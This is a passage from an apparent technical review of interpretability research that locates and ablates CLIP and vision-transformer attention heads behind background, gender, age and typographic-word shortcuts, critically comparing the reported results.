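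| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 92.7 → 94.4 |
| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 | 77.7 → 81.4 | 87.5 → 88.7 |
| CLIP | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 | 50.7 → 74.4 | 72.7 → 79.0 |

As in the earlier CLIP experiment, both groups with the unusual background improved in every model. But this experiment had no control with random components. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the random control gained 6.7 points on the worst group, more than Swin, MaxViT or DINOv2 gained here. The gains in those three models are therefore weak evidence that the scoring picked the right components.

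CLIP's gain of 23.7 points is about twice what Gandelsman and colleagues achieved in a ViT-B/16 by choosing heads based on their descriptions. CLIP also lost about ten points on each of the two easy groups. Some of the lost correct answers had probably depended on the background, but the removed components may also have carried information about the birds.

The models' starting accuracies are hard to compare. Balasubramanian and colleagues call the test zero-shot but don't explain how a model without a text encoder chooses between "waterbird" and "landbird". DINOv2's average of 98.3%, against 72.7% for CLIP, suggests a classifier trained on labelled birds. If the researchers trained it on Waterbirds, the classifier itself could have learned to rely on the background, and the table would reflect the classifier's bias as well as the encoder's.

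### How specialised the components are

The paper doesn't report which ten components the researchers removed from each model. They chose only from candidates in late layers, so the test doesn't cover earlier ones. The blocks in the next table are inferred from the number of candidates and each model's standard size. The last column gives the background gap, which is the accuracy a class loses on its unusual background, averaged over the two classes.

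| Model | Candidates | Blocks searched | Relative depth | Background gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 65 | last 5 of 12 | 0.67–1.00 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| DINO | 65 | last 5 of 12 | 0.67–1.00 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 65 | last 5 of 12 | 0.67–1.00 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| Swin | 134 | last 6 of 24 | 0.79–1.00 | 12.8 → 9.5 |
| MaxViT | 156 | last 4 of 11 | 0.73–1.00 | 17.8 → 12.9 |

The removal closed most of the gap in DINO, as it did in CLIP, where the gap fell from 41.4 to 9.1 points. It closed a little under half of the gap in DeiT and only about a quarter in Swin and MaxViT, probably in part because ten components are a smaller share of the candidates in those two models.

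The components of Swin and MaxViT also seem less specialised. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that single components in these models do not respond strongly to any property they tested, but several together can represent one. In another experiment, they needed about three components in the smaller models and about nine in Swin or MaxViT to find images that resemble a reference picture in one respect, such as its pattern.

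DeiT has many components that respond to location. The researchers ranked its components by location score, then used them three at a time, in ranked order, to retrieve the ImageNet pictures that best matched "forest" or "beach". The pictures became less relevant further down the ranking, but a large fraction of the components still retrieved suitable ones.

A test on whole layers also suggests duplication. The researchers replaced the direct contributions of layers with their averages, starting from the last layer, and measured ImageNet accuracy. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy fell to zero after they had replaced only the last few layers. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after they had replaced more than half the layers. Layers at many depths in those four models appear to contribute similar information to the output, so their background information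 may also be more spread out. DINO doesn't fit this explanation well, because its accuracy declined gradually even though ten components accounted for most of its background gap.

### Categories borrowed from CLIP

CompAlign trains its maps to reproduce CLIP's vectors, so the descriptions can only use distinctions that CLIP makes. If DINO separated two kinds of shoreline that CLIP treats alike, no text score would reveal it. The choice of seven location words is also arbitrary, and a shortcut that resembles none of them would go undetected.

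The maps may assign a component a role it lacks. Ducks in ImageNet usually appear near water, so a component that responds only to ducks will also vary with the amount of water in the picture. A map trained on such images could turn its output partly towards "sea" or "marsh", which would raise the score because the score uses the same images. Selecting against the bird score reduces this risk, but the error remains possible in DeiT because the rate of matching names is low.

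The search for similar images is somewhat reassuring because it uses CLIP only to select the components, then compares images in the model's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" components retrieved other bags in a similar glossy material. The maps could not have created that difference, so the models must have some specialised components of their own. CLIP's vocabulary is therefore more likely to make the method miss something than to make its findings wrong.

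Sparse autoencoders can find features without first mapping them into CLIP's space. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used them to extract about 6,600 features from all layers of ViTs, including the early layers that Balasubramanian and colleagues left out.

### CIGMA's foreground and background scores

*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) scores heads without text. It measures how much each head contributes to a model's sensitivity to the background by removing the head and rerunning the network. The score therefore includes indirect effects and can pick out early heads.

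The procedure uses 40% of the training images that the model classifies correctly:

1. For each image, optimise a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while leaving the model's predicted probabilities nearly unchanged. Treat the top 35% of pixels as foreground and the rest as background.
2. Replace the background with the image's average colour and record how far the probabilities move. Do the same for the foreground.
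3. Remove one head by setting its weights to zero, and measure the effect of the background again.
4. Repeat for every head, rank the heads by how much their removal reduces the effect of the background, and delete the top 16.

The distance between probabilities is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$. With $q$ for the model's original probabilities and $q_{-\text{bg}}$ for those without the background, the score of head $h$ is

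$$\mathrm{CIGMA}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{JS}\big(q_i, q_{i,-\text{bg}}\big) - \mathrm{JS}\big(q_i^{(-h)}, q_{i,-\text{bg}}^{(-h)}\big)\Big].$$

The superscript $(-h)$ marks the network without the head. A separate *background influence ratio* divides the effect of removing the background by the sum of the effects of removing the background and removing the foreground.

The main results in *CIGMA* come from InternVL2-26B, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.5-13B, which connect an image encoder to a language model. All three models learned from text, so the results don't show whether the CLIP result extends to networks trained without captions. Across three collections of small images, *CIGMA* reports accuracy gains of 7.6 to 24.8 points and reductions in background reliance of 79.5% to 88.1%. On Waterbirds, removing 16 heads from InternVL2-26B raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%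 and worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 86.2%. For blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.4% to 84.7%.

The score may not isolate the background well. Its "foreground" consists of the pixels that preserve the model's prediction, whether or not they show the object. If a model recognises a duck by the water, the mask will keep the water, and the head that carries information about the water to the output may not score high. The optimisation also minimises nearly the same divergence that the score later uses to measure background reliance. A high score may therefore identify a head that spreads weak evidence from outside the most important pixels rather than one that carries a shortcut.

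The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. In PaperNotes' *CIGMA*, a third-party summary, InternVL2-26B's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet rises from 68.0% to 90.4% in the main results. In a second experiment that varies the number of removed heads, the same model starts at 79.6% and reaches only 82.1% with 16 heads removed. The second experiment used a random 80% of the data, but that shouldn't raise the starting accuracy by 11.6 points or shrink the gain from 22.4 points to 2.5.

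The results by layer raise a similar problem. Of the 16 heads, four are in blocks 1–4, eight in blocks 5–12 and four in later blocks. Removing any one group lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points, while removing all three supposedly raised it by at least 7.6 points. Removing the groups separately reduced the background influence ratio by a total of 0.068, but PaperNotes' figures for InternVL2-26B imply a reduction of 0.28 to 0.39 when all 16 heads are removed. Heads can interact, but the interactions would have to be very large to explain these differences.

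Maliha and Hougen conclude that most of the removed heads are in the middle layers, but the middle group has twice as many blocks as the early group, and both lost one head per block. The same block number also falls at different relative depths in different networks, since block 12 is halfway through a network of 24 blocks but a quarter of the way through one of 48. CIGMA's ranking is repeatable, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between runs on different images, but it provides little evidence that the removed heads are concentrated at a particular depth.

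PaperNotes also mentions a test on a ViT-B/16 that classifies brain scans. After 16 heads were removed, the model detected some tumours it had missed, and its heat maps moved towards the lesions. This model is closer to an ordinary vision transformer, but a few corrected cases don't show how removing the heads affects results on a whole test set.

### Heads that attend to axis labels and colour bars

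In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, Bahador (2025) fine-tuned a ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads on synthetic spectrograms, which are plots of sound frequency over time. The model had to predict when a chirp starts and its starting and ending frequencies. The plots also contained titles, axis labels and colour bars.

Several early heads attended to this extra material. In layer 1 (relative depth 0.08), one head attended to text and another to the colour bar, and heads in layer 4 (0.33) attended to parts of the colour bar and its labels. Heads that attended only to the chirp appeared in layer 4 and in layers 6 to 11 (0.50 to 0.92). Bahador then set the weights of one head at a time to zero, which raised the model's mean squared error by an average of 0.11% for heads in layers 1 to 3 (0.08 to 0.25) and 0.34% for heads in layer 6 (0.50).

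The early heads may matter little because the model doesn't use colour bars, or because other heads perform the same function, a possibility Bahador raises. Even the larger effect is only a third of one percent. The averages also combine the text and colour-bar heads with all the others in their layers. Bahador doesn't show that the extra elements predicted the chirp's position in training, so they are irrelevant features rather than spurious ones. Training doesn't reward a network for relying on a colour bar that, unlike the background in Waterbirds, carries no information about the answer.

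### Other carriers of the background

Balasubramanian and colleagues removed ten components, and Maliha and Hougen removed 16 heads. Neither number cleanly separates the components that carry background information from the rest. After the removal, DeiT still had a background gap of 12.5 points and MaxViT one of 12.9, so background information must still have reached the output in both models.

According to PaperNotes, CIGMA's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet peaked at 16 removed heads and fell to 80.2% at 32. Stopping at 16 makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but the next 16 heads might carry both background and object features, so removing them could reduce reliance on the background and still lower accuracy. An experimenter could test whether the chosen heads are the only ones that carry background features by removing more heads and measuring the background gap separately from the model's ability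 to recognise birds.

Even a complete ranking of single heads could miss some that carry background information. If two heads carry the same information about a forest, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both will receive low scores. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues found this kind of dependence in Llama 3 language models. Several small sets of heads were each sufficient for a task, and a head's role depended on which other heads were active. The duplication in ImageNet-trained vision models makes a similar arrangement plausible there, but the Waterbirds experiments did not test combinations of heads.

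## Finding the CLIP heads behind errors on background, gender and age

A head's list of sentences can be about places even if the head causes no mistakes, so the list doesn't reliably show whether the head carries a shortcut. Locate-Then-Correct, a method by Yeo and colleagues, instead compares images that CLIP gets wrong with similar images that it gets right, and looks for the heads that account for the difference. The method needs labels but no verbal description of the spurious feature, so the researchers could apply it to gender as well as to backgrounds. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 21 to 30 points in three sizes of CLIP. Most of that gain came from strengthening the heads that recognise birds rather than from removing the spurious heads.

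### Choosing heads by comparing errors with correct answers

The method uses the decomposition of CLIP's image vector into one contribution per head. With $c^{\ell,h}$ for the contribution of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $t_y$ and $t_{\bar y}$ for the text vectors of a class and its rival, the head's score is

$$V^{\ell,h} = \langle c^{\ell,h}, t_y\rangle - \langle c^{\ell,h}, t_{\bar y}\rangle.$$

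On Waterbirds this is the head's vote for one bird label over the other. The researchers then proceed as follows:

1. Keep only the images whose background contradicts the class, which are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.
2. Separate the images that CLIP classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.
3. In each image, give a 1 to the head with the highest score and a 0 to every other head.
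4. Average these values over each set of images, which gives the share of images that each head "wins".
5. Subtract each head's share among the correctly classified images from its share among the misclassified ones.

A head counts as spurious if its difference is greater than $1/n$ and as a class head if its difference is less than $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of heads that win at least one image.

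Suppose one head wins 60% of the misclassified images and 20% of the correctly classified ones, a second wins 10% of the misclassified and 50% of the correctly classified, and three others share the rest. Five heads win at least one image, so the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. The first head is spurious because its difference is +0.4, and the second is a class head because its difference is −0.4.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the score refers to the predicted class or the correct one. The subtraction isolates the heads behind the errors only if the top-scoring head on a misclassified image is the one that contributed most to the wrong prediction.

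The procedure uses only images with contradictory backgrounds because the others don't show whether the model relied on the bird or the background. When a waterbird sits on water, both favour the answer "waterbird". When it sits in a forest, they favour different answers, so a correct answer suggests that the bird heads had more influence than the background heads, and a wrong one suggests the reverse. Yeo and colleagues tested this restriction by running the procedure on all images. In ViT-B/16, it then misidentified a spurious head as a class head, and worst-group accuracy after the corrections was 15% instead of 73.3%. In ViT-L/14 the procedure found the same heads either way, and in ViT-H/14 worst-group accuracy fell by only two points.

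Only 240 of the labelled images have a contradictory background. For some model sizes, fewer than 50 were enough to choose the best heads.

The comparison finds heads that push towards wrong answers, but it doesn't show why they do. If most of the errors are landbirds on water, a head that slightly favours "waterbird" in every picture could come first on many of them without responding to water. The winner-takes-all step also leaves out any head that regularly comes second.

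### Removing spurious heads and strengthening class heads

The method makes two corrections, both to the final sum only, so later layers never respond to them. One is mean ablation of the spurious heads. The other, which the paper calls *knowledge injection*, strengthens the class heads. The researchers asked GPT-4o for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, encoded the two sides of each difference with CLIP's text encoder, and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction $u$ of length 1. Each class head's contribution then changes to

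$$c \leftarrow c + \langle c,u\rangle\, u,$$

which doubles the part of it that lies along $u$. The procedure repeats this for every difference on the list. If two differences had nearly the same direction, the head's contribution along it would grow almost fourfold.

Oddly, the paper's example of such a pair is "water background" and "land background". Doubling that direction in a head that carries scenery would strengthen the shortcut, so the correction is safe only in heads that carry the bird and little else.

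The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent. For the second row, the researchers chose heads by reading TextSpan's sentence lists, as Gandelsman and colleagues had done.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan, removed | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Spurious heads removed | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
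| Both corrections | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both corrections, random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Ablation alone added 12.8, 7.3 and 10.2 points, while strengthening alone added 17.6, 28.4 and 19.4. The two gains overlap. Once the class heads were strengthened, ablating the spurious heads added only 6.0 points in ViT-B/16 and less than two in the larger models. Yeo and colleagues call ablation insufficient compared with strengthening.

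Only the ablation row tests localisation, meaning whether the chosen heads carry the shortcut. In ViT-L/14, removing the single head chosen by the method gained 7.3 points, whereas removing the heads chosen by reading gained 17.3. Background information in that model evidently reaches the answer through more heads than the one found by comparing errors.

The strengthening result is better evidence about core features. Applying the same GPT-4o directions to CLIP's whole image vector gave worst-group accuracies of 45.6%, 45.2% and 42.8%, no real improvement on the unedited model. Applying them only to the class heads raised worst-group accuracy to between 67% and 73%. Those heads must represent the bird with less of other features mixed in than the whole image vector does.

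The random-head control applied both corrections to random heads, and accuracy fell below that of unedited CLIP in all three sizes. Strengthening a random head can amplify background features, which alone could explain the fall. Gandelsman and colleagues had only removed random heads, and their best selections improved accuracy in two of the three models. Yeo and colleagues report no control that only removes random heads, so it is unclear how much of their 7 to 13 point gain from ablation depends on choosing the right heads.

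The figures also depend on details of the setup. Removing the heads chosen with TextSpan gained 17.3 points in ViT-L/14, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues reported a gain of 25.2. The prompts may have differed, and the people reading TextSpan's output may have chosen different heads. The results for Locate-Then-Correct vary with the list of differences that GPT-4o writes. Across three lists, it averaged 73.6% and 74.4% in the two smaller models, close to the main results, but only 66.7% in ViT-H/14, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

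The abstracts of the preprint and the ICML 2026 version, *Locate then Correct*, both claim a gain in worst-group accuracy of more than 50% over other methods that need no training. The preprint's figures come close to that only against unedited CLIP, where the relative gains are 47%, 68% and 42%. Against the best other method at each model size, the gains are 5.2, 1.3 and 10.6 points. Ortho-Cali, the best other method in the two smaller models, edits the text vectors and not the heads. It reached 73.3% in ViT-L/14, so a high score on Waterbirds doesn't require finding where the model represents the background.

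The corrections also improved a classifier trained on Waterbirds with extra weight on the rare groups. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 72.3% to 86.4% with ViT-B/16, from 81.6% to 89.6% with ViT-L/14 and from 85.7% to 89.1% with ViT-H/14. The classifier had apparently still been using the same heads after training.

### Do the heads transfer to photographs of other animals?

If a head carries backgrounds in general, removing it should also help when the animal is not a bird and the picture is not a collage. CounterAnimal can test this because it has an easy set of animals in usual settings and a hard set of animals in unusual ones. According to *SwordBench*, it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animals from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife, and its creators removed poor or ambiguous pictures by hand.

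Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they found on Waterbirds and had CLIP classify images with all 1,000 ImageNet labels as options. The table gives accuracy on the 5,926 hard images.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan, removed | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

On CounterAnimal, Locate-Then-Correct gained 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points. The gain in ViT-L/14 amounts to about a dozen images. Even these small gains may not come from removing the Waterbirds heads, because the method again strengthened class heads as well. For each animal, the researchers looked up the class that CLIP most often confused it with on the easy set, such as the arctic fox for the polar bear, and asked GPT-4o how the two differ. They don't report results for ablation alone.

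Removing the TextSpan heads lowered accuracy at every size, by up to 3.6 points. One possible reason is that these heads also carry information about the animals. Another is that even an unusual background can be useful. Grass may make "polar bear" less likely, but it also rules out hundreds of the 1,000 labels, from aircraft to kitchen appliances. Waterbirds has only two labels, so the background can't help in this way there.

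The paper also reports the gap between accuracy on the easy and hard sets, but this adds no information beyond the hard-set accuracy. For each model size, every method's gap and hard-set accuracy add up to the same total, within rounding, so the researchers must have measured every gap from the unedited model's accuracy on the easy set. The gaps therefore don't show whether the edits also changed accuracy on the easy set.

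CounterAnimal may be a poor test of background heads. *Concept Regions Matter* notes that the dataset is split into easy and hard sets by CLIP's accuracy, so the hard set could have more difficult poses and small animals as well as unusual backgrounds. In that paper's analysis of a ViT-B/16, confusions between look-alike species made up 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimal. Rubinstein and colleagues found that isolating the animal from its background left the accuracy gap between the easy and hard sets almost unchanged in some CLIP models, at around 10 points in one ViT-L/14 and 6 in one ViT-H/14. Intervening on background heads could not close the gap that remains after the background is removed.

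The transfer may have failed because the Waterbirds heads carry something specific to water, forest and the two bird labels. Or the heads may carry backgrounds in general, while CounterAnimal's errors mostly have other causes. An ablation on collages of other animals, with the bird heads left untouched, would help decide between these explanations.

### One head for the background and another for its link to birds

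Yeo and colleagues argue that some heads carry the background itself, while others carry its association with the bird classes, and that the errors come from the association heads.

To find the background heads, they had CLIP name the background instead and looked for the heads that contributed most to its correct answers. In ViT-B/16, the top head differed from the one behind the bird errors. The table lists the top head of each kind with its relative depth. "L10H10" means head 10 in layer 10, both counted from 0.

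| Model | Behind the bird errors | Background | Bird class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | L10H10 (0.92) | L11H6 (1.00) | L11H5 (1.00) |
| ViT-L/14 | L23H14 (1.00) | L22H2 (0.96) | L23H2 (1.00) |
| ViT-H/14 | L30H11 (0.97) | L28H11 (0.91) | L31H2 (1.00) |

The paper's main text labels the background head of ViT-B/16 "L11H16", but that model has only 12 heads per layer, numbered 0 to 11. The appendix lists L11H6 with sentences about the Namib Desert, Alaskan mountains and the Everglades, so "L11H16" is almost certainly a misprint for "L11H6".

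Three observations support the distinction. Removing the background heads hurt CLIP's ability to name the background much more than removing the association heads did. Removing the association heads also did little harm when CLIP had to name bird and background together, with labels such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Finally, the researchers generated captions and used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the words of a text, to see which words each kind of head matched. Background heads matched words such as "forest" and "bamboo", class heads matched words such as "tern" and "gull", and association heads matched some of both.

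A simpler explanation would fit these observations equally well. Both heads may carry backgrounds but write them in different directions. L11H6 might write the background nearly at right angles to the difference between "waterbird" and "landbird", where it hardly affects the answer, while L10H10 writes it partly along that difference. Removing L10H10 would then correct bird errors, and CLIP could still identify the background from L11H6 and other heads. The "association" would be the angle between what a head writes and that difference. L10H10's sentence list is consistent with this explanation, since it begins with boating on a lake, rural farmland and a garden pond.

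ViT-L/14 is harder to fit into either account. The list for L23H14, the head behind its bird errors, includes dogs, soaring birds, fish, bikes and boats, so someone looking for place heads would pass over it. Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled the model's background head, L22H2, "locations". Removing place heads clearly helped ViT-L/14 in both teams' experiments, which it should not have done if such heads carried scenery without affecting the bird answer. Background and association heads are therefore unlikely to be cleanly separated in this model.

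### Gender heads and occupation

Gender can act as a spurious feature, just as a background can. If most nurses in the training pictures are women, looking like a woman will count as evidence for "nurse". Yeo and colleagues tested this on GenderBias-VL, a set of synthetic pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. They paired each occupation with one that people associate with the other gender, such as pilot with flight attendant. They used 25 occupations to find the heads and the other 152 for evaluation, and measured bias as the difference in CLIP's accuracy between men and women.

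The top gender head was in the last layer of every model (relative depth 1.00): L11H4 in ViT-B/16, L23H4 in ViT-L/14 and L31H7 in ViT-H/14. Unlike with backgrounds, the researchers found no separate association heads, and the heads that carried gender also caused the errors.

The table gives the average accuracy difference, in points, for the ten occupations where unedited CLIP was most biased.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
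|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan, removed | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Gender heads removed | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Occupation heads strengthened | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both corrections | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both corrections, random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

Correcting the random heads worked surprisingly well. It reduced the bias more than removing the gender heads did, and achieved between half and 85% of the full method's reduction. This is probably partly because the researchers selected the ten occupations with the largest differences, and almost any disturbance of a model will shrink differences selected for being extreme. The measure also ignores overall accuracy, so a model that failed on men and women alike would score as unbiased.

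The average over all occupations avoids the selection problem. Removing the gender heads lowered it from 16.3 to 10.9 points in ViT-B/16, from 12.9 to 10.7 in ViT-L/14 and from 15.2 to 12.4 in ViT-H/14. Correcting random heads lowered it to 12.2 in ViT-B/16, barely changed it in ViT-H/14 (15.0) and raised it to 14.6 in ViT-L/14. The chosen heads therefore matter more than random ones, but the results for the ten worst occupations exaggerate the difference.

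Gender heads also transferred better than the Waterbirds heads, at least in one model. The researchers removed them and had CLIP search FairFace, a collection of real face photographs, for pictures of "evil", "smart" or "criminal" people. They then measured skew, which reflects how far the more common gender's share of the first 1,000 results exceeded half. In ViT-B/16, skew fell from 31.3 to 16.8, which means that gender's share fell from roughly 68% to 59%. Skew fell only from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H/14.

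### L23H4 in a second study

In a separate experiment, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) found the same head in ViT-L/14 with a different method. Their paper, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used FACET, a set of real photographs of people labeled by occupation, gender and age. They kept 42 occupations and 25,416 images, on which CLIP's accuracy was 64.3%.

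For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contribution over all pictures of that occupation, then compared the average with text vectors for the occupation and for demographic terms such as "woman", "man" and "elderly". A head became a candidate if it matched one of these demographic terms clearly better than the rest and also responded to the occupation. They then removed the candidates by mean ablation.

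To measure bias, they took all pictures of one true occupation and asked whether CLIP's answers depended on gender. Their measure, Cramér's $V$, is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures, $G$ the number of demographic groups, $K$ the number of predicted classes, and $\chi^2$ the usual measure of how far a table departs from independence. $V$ is 0 if men and women receive the same mix of answers and 1 if their answers never overlap.

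The procedure selected four gender heads: L21H2 and L21H10 (relative depth 0.92), L22H14 (0.96) and L23H4 (1.00). Removing them lowered average $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. As a control, four random heads from the same layers were removed instead, and this was repeated ten times. $V$ stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. This control is fairer than the one in Locate-Then-Correct because it changes only which heads are removed within those layers.

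The effect is only 5% of the bias overall, but much larger in some occupations. CLIP labeled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The next table gives accuracy and errors for pictures of doctors, in percent.

| Heads removed | $V$ | Women called doctor | Women called nurse | Men called doctor | Men called nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
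| L23H4 | 0.237 | 26.3 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Yasser and colleagues conclude that L23H4 accounts for 87% of the reduction for doctors and 90% for craftsmen. But no head has a fixed share, because the heads overlap. For doctors, removing L21H2 alone or L21H10 alone would account for about 23% each, which would bring the total to about 130%. The percentages also refer only to the bias eliminated by removing all four heads. Removing L23H4 alone eliminated about 41% of $V$ for doctors and 19% for craftsmen. With all four heads removed, CLIP still called more than half of the female doctors nurses.

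The ablation also raised accuracy by 7.6 points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers but lowered it by 5.4 for nurses, presumably because CLIP had been using gender to recognise female nurses. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 improved and seven got worse. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat ablation as a diagnostic tool and do not recommend it for making CLIP fair.

One step in the selection is circular, because the researchers tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds on the same images that they used for the results, and kept the one that gave the lowest $V$ without losing accuracy. This could inflate the effect of the four heads as a group. The objection is weaker for L23H4, because its effect on doctors is large and Yeo and colleagues had already found it with other pictures and another selection rule.

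L23H4 encodes more than gender. The sentences Yeo and colleagues list for it describe playful siblings, a young person, three people, a woman and a man. (*Pruning the Paradox* lists the same five sentences for head 11 of that layer, which may be a mistake.) "People head" would be a better name. Removing such a head deletes gender along with whatever else it encodes about the people in a picture.

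*Pruning the Paradox* describes this overlap across whole models. Madasu, Lal and Howard zeroed the attention weights of all heads with a fully consistent sentence list. They report that this reduced social bias but also lowered ordinary accuracy, and by more than removing the same number of other heads at random did. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, fell from 68.2% to 51.7%. Removing heads in bulk is clearly too coarse. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) includes a milder alternative, which replaces a demographic head's output at the class token with a standard demographic vector instead of deleting it.

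### Is age bias really diffuse?

Yasser and colleagues repeated the procedure for age and found no comparable head. Their three candidates were L21H5 (0.92), L22H4 (0.96) and L23H4 again. Removing them lowered average $V$ for age only from 0.224 to 0.222, while removing random heads gave 0.226. In pictures of guards, CLIP recognised 89.3% of young people but 44.8% of older ones, and removing the candidates raised $V$ slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. The researchers suggest that CLIP encodes age more diffusely than gender, but add that their way of ranking heads may work badly for age.

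The data can't settle this. Only seven occupations showed significant age bias, against 19 for gender, so there was less to remove. The guards are an especially weak test because only 29 of them are older. Removing L23H4 lowered accuracy for older guards from 44.8% to 41.4%, a difference of one photograph. Age also lacks a sharp boundary like the one between "man" and "woman", and a head could encode wrinkles or grey hair without matching the text vectors for "elderly" or "senior".

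Like Locate-Then-Correct, the test measures only direct effects, so age would appear to be spread across several heads if a single early head detected grey hair and several late heads passed that information on.

### Removing heads can help where there is no shortcut

Accuracy often rises after a head is ablated, but this may not mean the head was spurious. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*. They took a Base-size CLIP model trained on Chinese captions and disabled its 144 heads one at a time while it searched for the photograph that matched a caption. To disable a head, they cut its attention to the image patches to a tenth and let the remaining weights increase to compensate. Later layers then ran on the changed tokens, so the results include indirect effects.

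Disabling one head in layer 11 raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Mean recall averages how often the right picture is among the first one, five and ten results. Disabling any one of four other heads in layers 9 to 11 raised it by 0.8 or 0.9 points. The best result from 144 attempts will be partly luck, but disabling all the individually harmful heads together also raised recall on separate test images, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

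This task has no label that a background or a gender could falsely predict. Captions describe whole scenes, so the lake behind a duck may be the detail that identifies the right match. Lin and colleagues suspect that the harmful heads carry spurious cues or noise from the training data, but they don't test this. The heads might just as well add accurate information that doesn't help match these captions.

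By this standard, the 0.42-point rise in overall accuracy that Yasser and colleagues observed is not evidence of a gender head, since removing a head can produce a larger gain with no shortcut involved. The evidence is that CLIP's answer changed from "nurse" to "doctor" for many female doctors but hardly changed for male doctors.

Which heads are harmful also depends on the images. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs to search for the best set of heads to disable in another Base-size CLIP. On a different benchmark, disabling these heads raised the share of cases where the model ranked the right image first from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for non-natural images.

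## Heads that read written words in images

CLIP may classify an object by a word written on it. If "Goose" is printed across a photograph of a cat, it may answer "goose". Researchers call a picture with a misleading word in it a *typographic attack*. The word is a spurious feature because writing in captioned pictures often names the thing shown, as a product label does, but adding a word to a picture doesn't change what the picture shows. In CLIP's vision transformers, a small share of the heads carries much of a word's influence to the output. Switching those heads off raises accuracy on objects with misleading words on them by 12 to 23 points and lowers it on ordinary photographs by less than one, but it also damages the model's ability to read.

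Written words make a cleaner test of localisation than backgrounds because an experimenter can add a word without altering the object itself, whereas redrawing a background may alter the object in front of it. The experimenter also knows which patches contain the word and which wrong answer to expect. A word can lower accuracy by covering part of the object, but that alone would not make CLIP answer with the word.

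### The discovery in a convolutional CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described the error in a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. The model contains *multimodal neurons*, which respond to a concept in several forms, including writing. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire.

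Newer models still make this error. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models tested on real photographs in the SCAM benchmark.

Multimodal neurons are poor targets for repair because removing the finance neuron would remove information about piggy banks along with dollar signs. Repair by ablation needs a component that represents the written word before the model combines it with the object. Attention heads are plausible candidates, and some of the sentence lists that Gandelsman and colleagues produced for late heads were about letters.

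### When the word reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at each layer of five OpenCLIP models, one to name the object and one to name the word. The object probe improved gradually with depth. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half of every model, and exceeded 99% at the last layer. That rise shows when the word reaches the class token, but not when the patch tokens first represent it. Both probes generally improved after attention layers and got worse after MLPs, so the researchers searched the attention heads for the components responsible.

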